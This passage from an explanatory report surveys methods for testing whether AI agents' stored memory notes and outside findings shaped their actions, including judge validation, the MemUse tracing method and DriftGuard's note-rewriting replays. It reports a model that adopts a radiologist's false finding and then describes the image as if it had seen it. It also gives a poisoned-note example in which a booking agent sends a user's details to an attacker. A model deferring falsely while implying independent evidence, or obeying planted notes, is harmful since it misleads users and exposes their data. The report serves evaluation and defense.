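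Since the two copies are separate runs, a single disagreement may be due to chance. The tester should continue from the same saved state several times before drawing conclusions about any one fact.

### Scoring without relying on explanations

Software can score the spreadsheet by comparing its entries with the log. Zhan and colleagues scored actions similarly, by checking whether the agent's tool call had exactly the right tool and arguments. Free text is harder to score, so testers often use another model to judge it.

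Roy and colleagues used a judge to decide whether a model's explanation mentioned any disagreement with the false finding. The judge and a simple search for certain word patterns agreed on 265 of 293 explanations, or 90 percent, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.42. Few explanations mentioned a disagreement, so two methods that labeled nearly every explanation "no" would agree most of the time. An earlier version of the study had reported 100 percent agreement for one condition, based on 25 cases that both methods labeled "no". To validate a judge, a tester needs enough cases where the correct label is "yes".

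Even a perfect judge would have learned little from these explanations. In one case, Opus 5 first described both halves of the diaphragm as having a normal dome shape. After receiving the radiologist's false finding, it described a loss of that shape, as the radiologist had. Someone who read only the second explanation would think the model had based its answer on the image. To find out what influenced an agent, a tester has to compare what it did before and after the information arrived.

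### Whether a stored note influenced an action

Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, developed a method for this called MemUse. It works from recordings of ordinary runs, without withdrawing or changing anything. For each stored note that reaches the agent, the recording contains the exact text the agent received and everything else it could see at that moment. A judge model then answers five questions about the note:

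- Is it relevant to what the agent is doing?
- Does the recorded evidence confirm or contradict it?
- Does it add anything to what the agent could already see?
- Did it influence an action?
- Did that action help, harm or make no difference?

Comparing a note with what the agent could already see keeps the test from crediting the note for information that could have come from elsewhere. Suppose the library agent reads a note with the figure 92,400 and then puts 92,400 in the budget. If the planning document on its screen also gave that figure, the match doesn't show that the agent used the note. MemUse counts a note as acted on only if the agent used a detail that no other visible source gave for the same purpose, credited the note, or changed direction to follow it as soon as it arrived.

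Notes can also arrive more than once, so each copy has a credit window, the steps in which the agent's actions can count as influenced by that copy. The window opens when the agent first receives the copy and closes if a later copy takes over, for example because the later copy adds new text or the earlier one has left the transcript. The judge can still follow the consequences of an action after the window closes. A test that checked only the step in which a note arrived would have missed 52 percent of the notes that agents acted on, because the agents first acted on them in a later step.

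Xu and colleagues applied the method to 8,000 runs on SWE-bench programming tasks, using three memory products. The agent solved 72.7 to 73.4 percent of the tasks with memory and 73.0 percent without it. MemUse suggests why memory made so little difference. Most of the notes were irrelevant, and the agent didn't use 51 to 80 percent of the relevant ones, depending on the product. It acted on only 714 notes, of which 421 helped, 16 did harm, and 64 made no difference. The judge couldn't determine the effect of the other 213.

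A note's accuracy poorly predicted whether it would help or harm the run. Ten notes helped even though the evidence contradicted them, for example because testing a wrong fix revealed the real cause of a bug. The final result also did not show whether memory had helped, since 23 percent of the runs with a helpful note still failed, and 5 of the 16 with a harmful note succeeded.

The method is a limited measure of influence because a recording can't show whether the agent would have done the same thing without the note. Software checks that the judge read the relevant steps, but not that it understood them. The judge also had the correct solution to each task, which most users would not have, so its verdicts might be less reliable in ordinary use.

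In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a note's influence more directly by changing the note. They restored an agent to the moment before an action and continued the run twice, once with the original notes and once with one note rewritten to remove a suspected harmful instruction, keeping everything else the same. They repeated each comparison and used the majority result.

In one example, an agent booking a flight has five notes. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while a routine-looking one contains an attacker's payment address. Rewriting the routine-looking note is the only change that prevents the agent from sending the user's details to the attacker. Checking all five notes takes five extra runs from that point in the task.

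Changing one note at a time can also miss a real influence. If the library agent's 10 percent guess is in both a note and a planning document, rewriting either one alone may change nothing, because the agent can still read the guess in the other. The tester would have to change both copies together, and would need the log to know that they are copies. A reasonable compromise is to record every run and use replays only for the notes that matter most.

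### What published tests still lack

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that combines all these parts. Wang and colleagues point out that citation benchmarks leave out how tool calls, stored memories and earlier decisions shaped the answer. MemUse traces how stored notes affect an agent's actions, but it doesn't test whether the agent knows where a note came from.

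Existing tests of withdrawal are also much simpler than the library task. Park and colleagues used two-part conversations with the evidence still in view, and the chains in *PACMI* have only two steps. A budget that depends on an estimate, a tool result and two documents would have longer and more interconnected dependencies. How well leading agents trace such dependencies after compaction is unknown.

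The agent's own inferences get the least attention. Ranjan and colleagues tested a model's own words, but only in word pairs. One of the seven kinds of case in Zhan and colleagues' benchmark covers an assistant's suggestion that is later mistaken for the user's decision, but the suggestions come from prepared conversations, not from the tested model. A long test would have to let the agent make its own guesses, record them, and check several turns later whether the agent still treats them as guesses.

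A d′ of 1.96 is clearly better than chance, but nobody has measured how well a careful office worker with the same notes would do when a report is withdrawn. Without that human baseline, a tester can rank agents against one another but can't say whether the best of them is good enough to manage a budget unsupervised.
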